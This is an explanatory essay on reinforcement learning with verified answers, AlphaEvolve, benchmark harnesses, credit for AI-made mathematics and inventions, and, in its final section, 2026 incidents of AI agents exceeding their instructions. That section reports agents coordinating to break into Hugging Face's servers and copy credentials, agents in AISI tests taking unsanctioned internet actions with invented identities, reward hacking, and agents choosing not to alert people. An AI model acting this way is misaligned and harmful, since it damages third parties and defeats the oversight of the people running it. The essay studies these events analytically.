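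If all the answers are wrong, each reward equals the average and every score is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model therefore learns nothing from the hardest problems. Every score is also zero when all the answers are right or all are identical. With a 2 per cent success rate, the chance of getting at least one right answer is about 28 per cent in a group of 16 and only 15 per cent in a group of eight.

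This kind of training therefore needs varied answers, but it also benefits from consistent arithmetic. The program that writes the answers is usually different from the one that updates the network, and rounding can make them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. In an experiment at Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed partway through when this mismatch wasn't corrected. It ran smoothly when the two programs' results matched exactly, even though the model still sampled its answers.

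### New abilities or better odds

Researchers disagree about whether training with checked answers gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at finding answers it could already produce. Yue and colleagues argued for the second view. They compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries grew. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 tries. Training seemed to have made common solutions more reliable and rare ones less likely.

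Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026, except that their two models ended up performing equally well. They also built a hybrid that compared the two models' top-rated tokens at each step. When these differed, about 4 per cent of the time, the hybrid took its token from the trained model. Otherwise it sampled from the base model.

| Tries per problem | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
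|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

In their main experiment, the hybrid recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain in single-try accuracy from training. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35 per cent by itself. The trained model also wrote "Wait" much more often, usually before checking its work. But when the researchers inserted "Wait" into the base model's answers by a fixed rule, its accuracy fell from 10 to 4.5 per cent. The model had apparently learned in training to make a few choices at the right moments, and no simple rule could reproduce them.

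*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also supports the second view. It concludes that training changes which outputs a model tends to produce but leaves its internal representation of arithmetic errors much the same. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains how a model can lose solutions. If a right answer is rare, most groups of sampled answers will not contain it, so training does not reinforce it and strengthens other behaviour instead. In Zhou's tests, a model kept more of its rare solutions when training held it close to the base model on the problems whose solutions were at risk.

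On the other side, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a fall in the total number of solvable problems can hide gains. They followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 tries and found that some became solvable during ordinary training. The total still fell because a larger number of problems that had been solvable no longer were. They attribute these losses to training for too long on problems the model can already solve. A model that gets one answer in eight right is practically certain to succeed within 256 tries, so more practice on that problem cannot raise its pass@256, but it can still narrow the range of answers.

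They then trained a model only on problems where all eight of its answers had failed. Their version of the method did not subtract the group average, so the model could still learn to avoid its wrong answers. Its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. A refined version raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, which is only three more problems out of 30, and hardly changed the result on three larger tests.

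A model that fails at a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds once in 500 tries on average, it will fail 256 times in a row about 60 per cent of the time. In principle, a model that samples without excluding unlikely tokens can produce any text, much as Ashby's air molecules eventually spell out every equation. A "new" ability in such a model can therefore only be one that previously appeared too rarely to be useful.

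*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can produce such abilities by improving simpler skills that the model then combines. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60 per cent of the time, it will solve the problem about once in 27,000 tries. If training raises the figure to 90 per cent, the model will succeed about once in eight tries. In practice, it can now solve a problem it could not solve before, although training has only made each step more reliable.

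Cai and colleagues got larger gains by adding outside help. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve, showed it a teacher's worked solutions, and then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. This is good evidence that models can move beyond their old limits, but it does not show that they can do so through their own trials, because some of the improvement came from information in the teacher's solutions.

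Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, try to reconcile the two sides. In a small experiment, they trained an image classifier on data in which some categories were common and others rare, then trained it further with rewards. The range of images it could classify within a given number of tries shrank, which did not happen to a network that started from random weights. Practice on the rare categories helped at first, but the network gradually forgot the common ones. They propose that language models behave similarly, so that training can extend a model's range in unfamiliar subjects, where it has little to forget, while in familiar ones the losses hide the gains.

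The evidence so far suggests that ordinary training of this kind mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, and that it can do more if it concentrates on problems at the edge of the model's ability. Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by the standards of 2026. The results may not carry over to leading models, which have had far more of this training.

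### Varied answers without chance

Both repeated sampling and group training need answers that differ in useful ways. Pseudo-random numbers are enough to produce them, as with Ashby's chess machine. A designer could also remove the irregularity by using evenly spaced numbers. In the cat example, 16 such numbers between 0 and 1 at temperature 1 would give "mat" 11 times, "sofa" four times and "roof" once, whereas 16 random draws would miss "roof" about 22 per cent of the time. The position of each number within a token's range can then determine the next token, and so on to the end of the answer. The 16 answers follow the model's probabilities, and a rerun gives the same 16.

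A program could also list complete answers in order of probability, but the first few hundred could be the same solution with small changes in wording. This would be another form of Turing's "enormous block" of failures. Zhang and colleagues tested a random method that strongly favours answers with a high overall probability. With eight tries per problem, it solved 400 of the 500 competition problems, while ordinary sampling solved 408. On AIME problems, it nearly doubled the share of answers that ended in repetition. A systematic search would therefore have to spread its tries over different approaches, for example by starting each answer with a different method from a fixed list.

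Breaking loops might not require randomness either. Software can detect a repeated passage and select the model's second most likely token at that point. The experiments on temperature compare sampling with greedy decoding, not with a well-designed deterministic alternative, so they show that variety is useful but not that it has to come from chance. Random draws are popular because they are simple and easy to run in parallel, and because nobody has to decide in advance which differences will matter.

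### AlphaEvolve

Repeated sampling keeps only the answers that pass the check. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which the company's researchers described in *Nature* in January 2024, also used its successes as starting points for further attempts. A language model repeatedly rewrote a short piece of code, and FunSearch kept the versions that scored well on a mathematical problem. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, appeared in 2025 and, according to *The Little Scientist* (2026), can work on entire programs in several programming languages and pursue more than one goal at a time.

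*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the cycle. The system keeps a collection of programs, each representing a possible solution. An evaluator, written in ordinary deterministic code, runs and scores every program. The system then puts some of the better programs into a prompt, asks a language model to improve on them, scores the results and adds them to the collection. Ashby's scheme works the same way, except that it uses a Geiger counter where this system uses a language model.

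AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices, which are grids of numbers with four rows and four columns. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A four-by-four matrix can be treated as a two-by-two matrix of blocks, so using his method first on the blocks and then within them takes 7 × 7, or 49, multiplications. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 and works for complex numbers, which include the square roots of negative numbers.

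The saving grows when the method is nested by replacing each number with a block of numbers. For matrices with 1,024 rows, five levels of nesting reduce the number of multiplications from about 282 million to 255 million. Other known methods need even fewer for enormous matrices, but they are too cumbersome to use.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the language model's task was to improve a program that searches for matrix multiplication methods, rather than to write down the 48 multiplications itself. The starting program could be a standard optimiser, which begins with a fixed number of multiplications and adjusts their coefficients to reduce the error. AlphaEvolve changed how that program searched. Across 54 combinations of matrix sizes, the resulting programs matched the best known method in 38 cases and beat it in 14. Anyone can check such a method by multiplying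 it out, so the result is no less certain because chance played a role in finding it.

AlphaEvolve's developers also ran *ablations*, removing parts of the system one at a time, on matrix multiplication and a problem in geometry, and each removal made the results worse. One ablation removed the evolution itself, so that the model always started from the original program instead of building on earlier successes. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports similar results from an independent open-source system of the same type. On one problem, fitting 26 circles into a square with the largest possible total radius, a simple baseline needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system.

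Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) were more sceptical in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They compared code evolution with two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had worked on, giving each method a budget of $20 per problem. Because AlphaEvolve is not public, they used a similar system, ShinkaEvolve, to represent code evolution. The first simpler method was repeated sampling, which runs the same prompt through a model many times and keeps the best program. The second added to the prompt a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, regardless of their scores.

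Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the second method did so on six. Against AlphaEvolve's published results, plain sampling did as well or better on two problems and the second method on four, probably at a much lower cost. AlphaEvolve was far ahead on one problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. It found an arrangement of 593, while neither simple method got past 438. The researchers could afford only one run of ShinkaEvolve per problem, so small differences between the methods may be due to luck.

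The information people gave the system often mattered more than its search method. With expert hints in its prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached its best known result for the 26 circles in all three runs, but with a bare description of the problem it did so in only one. On another problem, where lower is better, every method had stopped at 0.3521, the same as AlphaEvolve. The researchers then restated the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, and all the methods, including plain repeated sampling, reached 0.3482.

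## Who is credited when an AI system scores, discovers or invents

The software around a language model can affect its results as much as the hints people put in its prompt. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI systems, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one set of surrounding software and 99.9 per cent with another.

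### One model, two scores

The games come without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed it. A score of 62.7 per cent therefore doesn't mean that Astra solved 62.7 per cent of the games.

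A language model can't play a game by itself. Engineers must write a *harness*, software that shows the model the current state of the game, passes on its moves and controls what the model sees of its own past. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets the model carry forward the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the private reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long conversations.

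OpenAI had already tested these two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. Like the absent-minded driver, the model did worse because it could not remember. It could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. With both features on, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

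ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for how much it reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The 37-point difference compares the best result in each column, and these came from different settings. Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum adds 45 points with the standard harness but less than one with the adapter, which lets the model remember. The effect of the harness therefore depends heavily on how much the model reasons, and no fixed number of points can be credited to the memory features.

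### Dividing the points

Neither the model nor the harness can score alone, so Astra's score can't be split by asking what each achieves without the other. We can instead measure how much each change added to an earlier score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent with the standard harness, 92.1 points below Astra's best result. Replacing Sol with Astra raised the score by 54.9 points to 62.7 per cent, and adding the memory features raised it by another 37.2 points.

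The split changes if the memory features are added first. Suppose they would have raised Sol's score by 25 points, as they did on the public games, to 32.8. Replacing Sol with Astra would then add 67.1 points. Averaging over the two orders credits the new model with 61 points and the memory features with 31. This average, which game theorists call the *Shapley value*, is a fair way to divide a joint gain when nobody can say which change should count first, but the result here depends on the assumed 25 points.

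Even so, it would be wrong to credit the 61 points to the model and the 31 to engineers. OpenAI's engineers designed the model's memory features, but they also trained the model, including to rely on its earlier reasoning. The adapter preserves reasoning that the model produced and contains no solutions to the puzzles, so most of the 37 points seem to measure how much forgetting lowers Astra's score rather than what engineers know about the games.

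ARC Prize still has a good reason to keep the standard harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's July results by saying that a fair comparison needs a standard method without company-specific settings. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports of Astra's launch, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, although the two models had used different harnesses. The comparable figure for Astra is 62.7, which is still a very large improvement. The 99.9 is more informative for someone deciding whether to use Astra for a long task, since any developer can switch on the same features.

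A third harness let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a similar jump for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent, with the Strands harness. The vendor reported this figure itself, and the comparison is fair only if both runs used the same games.

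### An enzyme system and four years of earlier work

With a game score, researchers can swap the harness and run the model again. This is harder with a scientific discovery, because much of what went into it may have been unpublished. In September 2026, according to Reuters, Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then asked in a headline, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* It reported that a Copenhagen research group said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

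Claude may have helped even if the group had already done most of the work. How much credit it deserves depends on what the group's findings contained. If they already identified the enzymes and suggested how they work together, Claude completed or confirmed an existing idea. If they contained only unexplained measurements, Claude may have supplied the idea itself.

One could test this by repeatedly giving the same model the same question without the group's findings and counting how often it reached the same conclusion. Repeated failure would show that the findings were needed, but not that they were enough, since the group had not announced the result on its own either. The reverse test, leaving the group to continue without Claude, is no longer possible.

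### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, about one problem in 11 led to a published result.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of the results followed one fixed procedure and took, on average, as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The exceptions include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. People edited the paper on that result to make it more readable.

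OpenAI also said that nearly every paper was one agent's response to a single prompt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. This matters for credit because people would have more chances to steer the argument in a long exchange. But OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat the claim as unverified until they can use the model to replicate the results.

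OpenAI had set out its view of authorship in August, when it released an earlier set of results, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The paper argued that naming a person as the author of a proof produced entirely by an AI system misrepresents both what the system did and what human intellectual work is. OpenAI's staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness. This separates having the ideas from answering for the mistakes, which authorship usually combines. OpenAI presented the October manuscripts more cautiously, as raw research data rather than polished papers.

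### Who checked the proofs

Mathematicians can check a proof by writing it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. When the collection appeared, only 127 of the solved problems came with a Lean proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives a later figure of about 42 per cent of the main results. It adds that a Lean proof does not show that a result is new or important.

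On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also repaired proofs and corrected claims in 14 other manuscripts.

It is unclear even who should be credited with finding the error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, citing *Scientific American*, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit.

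Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in or near his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. He expected the community to take time to accept the results.

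### Praise, anger and missing citations

Mathematicians were divided over the release. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had proved the zeta result would receive "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked", referring to one of the highest honours in mathematics. Infobae reports that Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era, while Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish. The Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and described the release as a show of power rather than scholarship.

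The criticism most relevant to credit, made in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, is that models trained on published papers often fail to cite the human work they draw on. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly, although OpenAI had said that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found better citations in the papers he looked at from the October collection.

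A more serious dispute concerns the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow that OpenAI claimed in September to have solved. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. The dispute resembles the one over the enzymes, except that the Copenhagen group says it shared its findings with the model, whereas OpenAI denies using the mathematicians' work.

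Choosing the question can also deserve credit. Several mathematicians suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with some of the questions, because these were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model did part of the work that people usually reserve for themselves, and that Lenat's program AM had attempted with simpler mathematics in the 1970s.

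### Why the law names only people

Mathematicians can leave open how credit is divided, but a patent applicant has to name an inventor. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, began testing this requirement in 2018. He applied in many countries for patents on a food container and an emergency light, and named his AI system DABUS as the only inventor.

Most courts and patent offices that considered Stephen Thaler's patent applications refused to accept his AI system, DABUS, as an inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that the Patent Act requires an inventor to be an "individual", which means a human being. The UK Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in 2023. An Australian judge ruled for Thaler in 2021, but five judges overturned the decision on appeal the next year. South Africa granted him a patent in 2021, but its patent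 office does not check whether applications meet the substantive requirements.

The refusals don't show that DABUS contributed nothing, because the courts were interpreting the word "inventor" in patent law. They could accept Thaler's account of how the inventions came about and still rule against him. The South African patent is equally weak evidence that DABUS did invent something. The American court did not rule on inventions that people make with the help of AI, and the British court said the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor, using DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

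Germany's Federal Court of Justice came closest to recording both the human inventor and the machine's role. In 2024 it confirmed that only a person can be an inventor, but it accepted an application that named Thaler as the inventor and stated that he had caused the AI system DABUS to generate the invention.

Thaler brought a similar case about copyright. He tried to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, listing another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The US Copyright Office refused, and a federal court upheld its decision in 2023. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit agreed that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The court did not consider the argument that Thaler was himself the author because he had built and used the machine, as he had not raised it in time. The Supreme Court declined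 to hear the case in March 2026. People can still register work they make with AI if they contribute enough of the expression themselves.

### Patents on inventions made with AI

The US Patent and Trademark Office first issued guidance on AI-assisted inventions in February 2024. It required a person to have contributed significantly, judged by a test that courts had developed for deciding who counts as a joint inventor. The office replaced that guidance in November 2025. The new version treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment or research databases, and drops the joint-inventor test when one person works with an AI system, because a machine can't be a joint inventor.

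The question is now whether the person *conceived* the invention, which means forming in their mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. Suppose a chemist asks a system for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and it returns one with instructions for making it. She had a goal, but the definite idea may have appeared first in the system's output. If she did not conceive the molecule, it may have no legal inventor.

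This gives applicants a reason to describe the machine's part as small. A company that sells AI models has the opposite incentive, because a discovery its model made alone is better advertising than one the model helped with. OpenAI's statement about authorship may be sincere, but it also suits the company. Patent applications and press releases are therefore unreliable evidence of how much the person and the machine each contributed.

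### How people divide praise and blame

The wording of such accounts affects how readers assign credit. Epstein and colleagues studied this in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), prompted by the sale of the portrait *Edmond de Belamy*. The French art collective Obvious made it with a neural network, partly using code that the artist and programmer Robbie Barrat had shared online. Christie's estimated the portrait's value at $7,000 to $10,000 and sold it in 2018 for $432,500.

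The researchers first asked people how humanlike they considered the AI and how they would divide responsibility for the work. People who saw it as more humanlike assigned it more responsibility. In another experiment, participants read about an AI-made artwork, with the system described as either a tool or an agent. Describing it as an agent led them to assign less responsibility to the artist and more to the technologist who had developed the system. The people involved had done the same things in both versions, so a headline in which a model "solves" a problem can change how readers assign credit without adding any evidence.

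Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argued in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023) that someone who gets a good text from a language model with little skill or effort deserves little praise for it, but can deserve full blame for a harmful text, because carelessness is enough for blame. For example, a user who publishes a false claim without checking it isn't excused by having put little work into the text.

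In *Credit and blame for AI-generated content* (2024), Earp and colleagues asked 1,802 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore to judge people who had produced something beneficial or harmful with a standard language model, with a model adapted to the user's earlier writing, or without AI. Participants generally gave more credit to users of the adapted model than to users of the standard one. The type of model made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception in China. British participants blamed people more for harmful results produced with either model than for those produced without AI.

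Workers who get less credit can also be paid less. In *The AI Penalization Effect* (2025), Kim and colleagues report a series of experiments with more than 3,300 participants, who proposed lower pay for workers who used AI, apparently because they thought these workers deserved less credit.

These judgments are about short, invented or simplified cases, and they don't show how credit ought to be divided. But the result about adapted models suggests that people count past effort toward credit when it has shaped the model. If that is reasonable for a user's own writing, it also seems reasonable for mathematicians whose papers helped train OpenAI's model.

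### Four ways to divide credit for one proof

People who argue about credit often rely on different principles. They might assign it based on control over the work, foresight of the result, effort, or the difference each contributor made. These principles give quite different answers for a typical proof from OpenAI's collection, which the fixed procedure produced from a single prompt.

If credit depends on control, much of it goes to OpenAI's staff, who set the procedure, could stop the run and decided what to publish. But they did not choose the steps of the argument, and they may not have chosen the question either, if the model generated it. Deep Blue's makers were in a similar position, since they could not have found its moves themselves.

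If credit depended on foresight, nobody would get much of it. OpenAI could expect some successes among 4,000 problems, but it could not have predicted this particular argument. Whoever first stated the conjecture may have foreseen the conclusion without knowing how to prove it. On Turing's view, an interesting result that nobody had anticipated would be a reason to credit the machine. However, a mathematician doesn't foresee a proof before finding it either, and she still gets credit. Foresight seems to matter more for deciding whether a programmer has built in the answer, as with the composer who hides her own symphonies in a program.

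If credit depends on effort, three hours of computing is very little next to the years of work in the papers the model learned from. The people who trained the model also have a claim, as does anyone who spends weeks turning an unreadable manuscript into something other mathematicians can use. It is doubtful that computing counts as effort, because although it uses electricity and costs money, people usually admire effort for being hard for the person who makes it.

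Under the fourth principle, credit depends on what would have happened without each contributor. There would have been no proof that week without the model, and probably none without the earlier literature. If both were necessary, each gets credit for the whole result, and the total is 200 per cent. The Shapley value solves this by giving each a half. But if the literature counts as nine separate papers, all of them necessary, the model's share falls to a tenth. Lenat's division of 60 per cent for himself and 40 for Eurisko has the same weakness, since it leaves out everyone else.

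Whether a contributor was replaceable also matters. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* makes this point about an earlier result, when an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős had proposed 80 years before. A mathematician reportedly got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. If so, the discovery may have come less from a better model than from OpenAI's decision to try many open problems. The test is not quite fair, though, because the mathematician already knew that the conjecture was false, while most people who had worked on it expected it to be true. Nobody outside the company can run even this test on the October proofs until the company releases the model.

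The question about differences is the best one for deciding who or what contributed to a proof, and experiments can partly answer it. But it should not determine who is responsible for a mistake. The model produced the sign error, and the literature may have contributed, but neither could have delayed publication. OpenAI's staff could have, and they knew that some of the unchecked proofs might be wrong. They could have waited for a Lean proof without understanding the argument.

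## AI agents that acted outside their instructions in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An *agent* here is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands and act on the results for hours or days. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the attack was over before OpenAI realised its agents were responsible.

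### The task and the attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure how well a model can attack software. In each exercise, the agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The instructions allowed only that weakness and warned that any other method would fail. OpenAI intended the agents to work without access to the internet or to each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have because it wanted to know what the models could do.

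Some of the exercises were probably impossible, as 198 of them, or 22 per cent, had never been solved by any OpenAI model. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible exercise left a request for help in a software service that all the agents used. Others found it and replied, and the agents began using the service as a message board. The 198 unsolved exercises made up 93 per cent of those discussed there.

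Researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the incident with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on its servers and copied login credentials and some private data. About 95 per cent of them used a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

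The agents divided the work. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others adopted rules for putting an action on hold or vetoing it. Some risked failing their own exercise to run an experiment that could help only the others.

### An attack that could not raise the score

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents found a way to work out the flag for any exercise. They could have submitted it for full marks, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't check how they had obtained it. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check this.

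METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. It examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In their written reasoning, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. An AI model made these classifications, and METR did not have time to check them carefully. The written reasoning may also be an incomplete account of what caused the agents' actions.

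Many agents had identified the attack as outside their task. One noted this and continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and it treated the post as permission. A few refused to take part. METR found that between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 agent records to study, many millions of tokens long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although that model had taken part in the attack. METR accepted no payment, but OpenAI supplied the computing power and could remove confidential details from the report. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the account of motives because they depend less on a model's interpretation.

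### When people could have stopped it

| Date in 2026 | What people saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run; those on call advised that it did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service, and took it offline |
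| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shut the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the ExploitGym runs and connect them with the break-in |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them should have led to an earlier response. In its technical report, it says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

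Speed was part of the problem, because the agents gained administrator-level access to several parts of Hugging Face's system less than 13 hours after they could first run commands on another part. Wiener had warned that people might understand a machine's actions too late to stop them. But on 27 June the staff had enough time and a working way to stop the run. They had linked the activity to the message board but misjudged how serious it was.

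OpenAI lost control of the agents' learned behaviour, at least from 8 to 19 July. Its supervision also did little to end the attack. Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident later that month. It gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, in a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent).

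In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer refused the change. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI ended all the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July.

AISI had given these agents internet access, so they did not break out of anything. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge seem impossible to solve by permitted means, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. AISI cannot yet say to what extent the agents treated the people they contacted as real or as part of the exercise.

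The percentages therefore do not estimate how often these models misbehave in ordinary use. They are also a weak basis for comparing the models, because a single agent took most of the actions during one long effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

### What people chose and what nobody chose

Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, called AISI's incident "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and missing filters. OpenAI's incident can be read the same way. People had trained the research model to persist and to work with other agents, then gave it impossible exercises, a large budget and no way to give up safely.

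Training had also rewarded similar conduct. In one exercise, an agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the test machine, changed the time and received a reward, which made such actions more likely in future. When OpenAI reviewed the records of one training run, it found that this kind of probing had increased during the run, as had serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents.

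Earning a reward in an unintended way is called *reward hacking*, and OpenAI has studied it for a decade. In an early example, a boat-racing program circled to collect the same targets instead of finishing the race. Eurisko exploited a scoring rule in much the same way with its warships with crews of 101.

The other reading is based on the fact that nobody chose the conduct itself. OpenAI had built a tool for agents to cooperate on a shared task, but these agents had separate tasks and no access to that tool. AISI had not asked for invented identities, and it wrote that the behaviour went further than it had expected. Many of OpenAI's agents wrote that the attack was out of scope before joining it, so they did not simply lack a rule.

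Both readings can be true, because the first explains where the behaviour came from and the second describes how little of it people foresaw. But the causal explanation is still incomplete. OpenAI has shown that the rewarded conduct resembled the later attack, but it has not reported retraining the model without those rewards to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR's investigation did not cover training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the causes.

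### Whether removing chance would have helped

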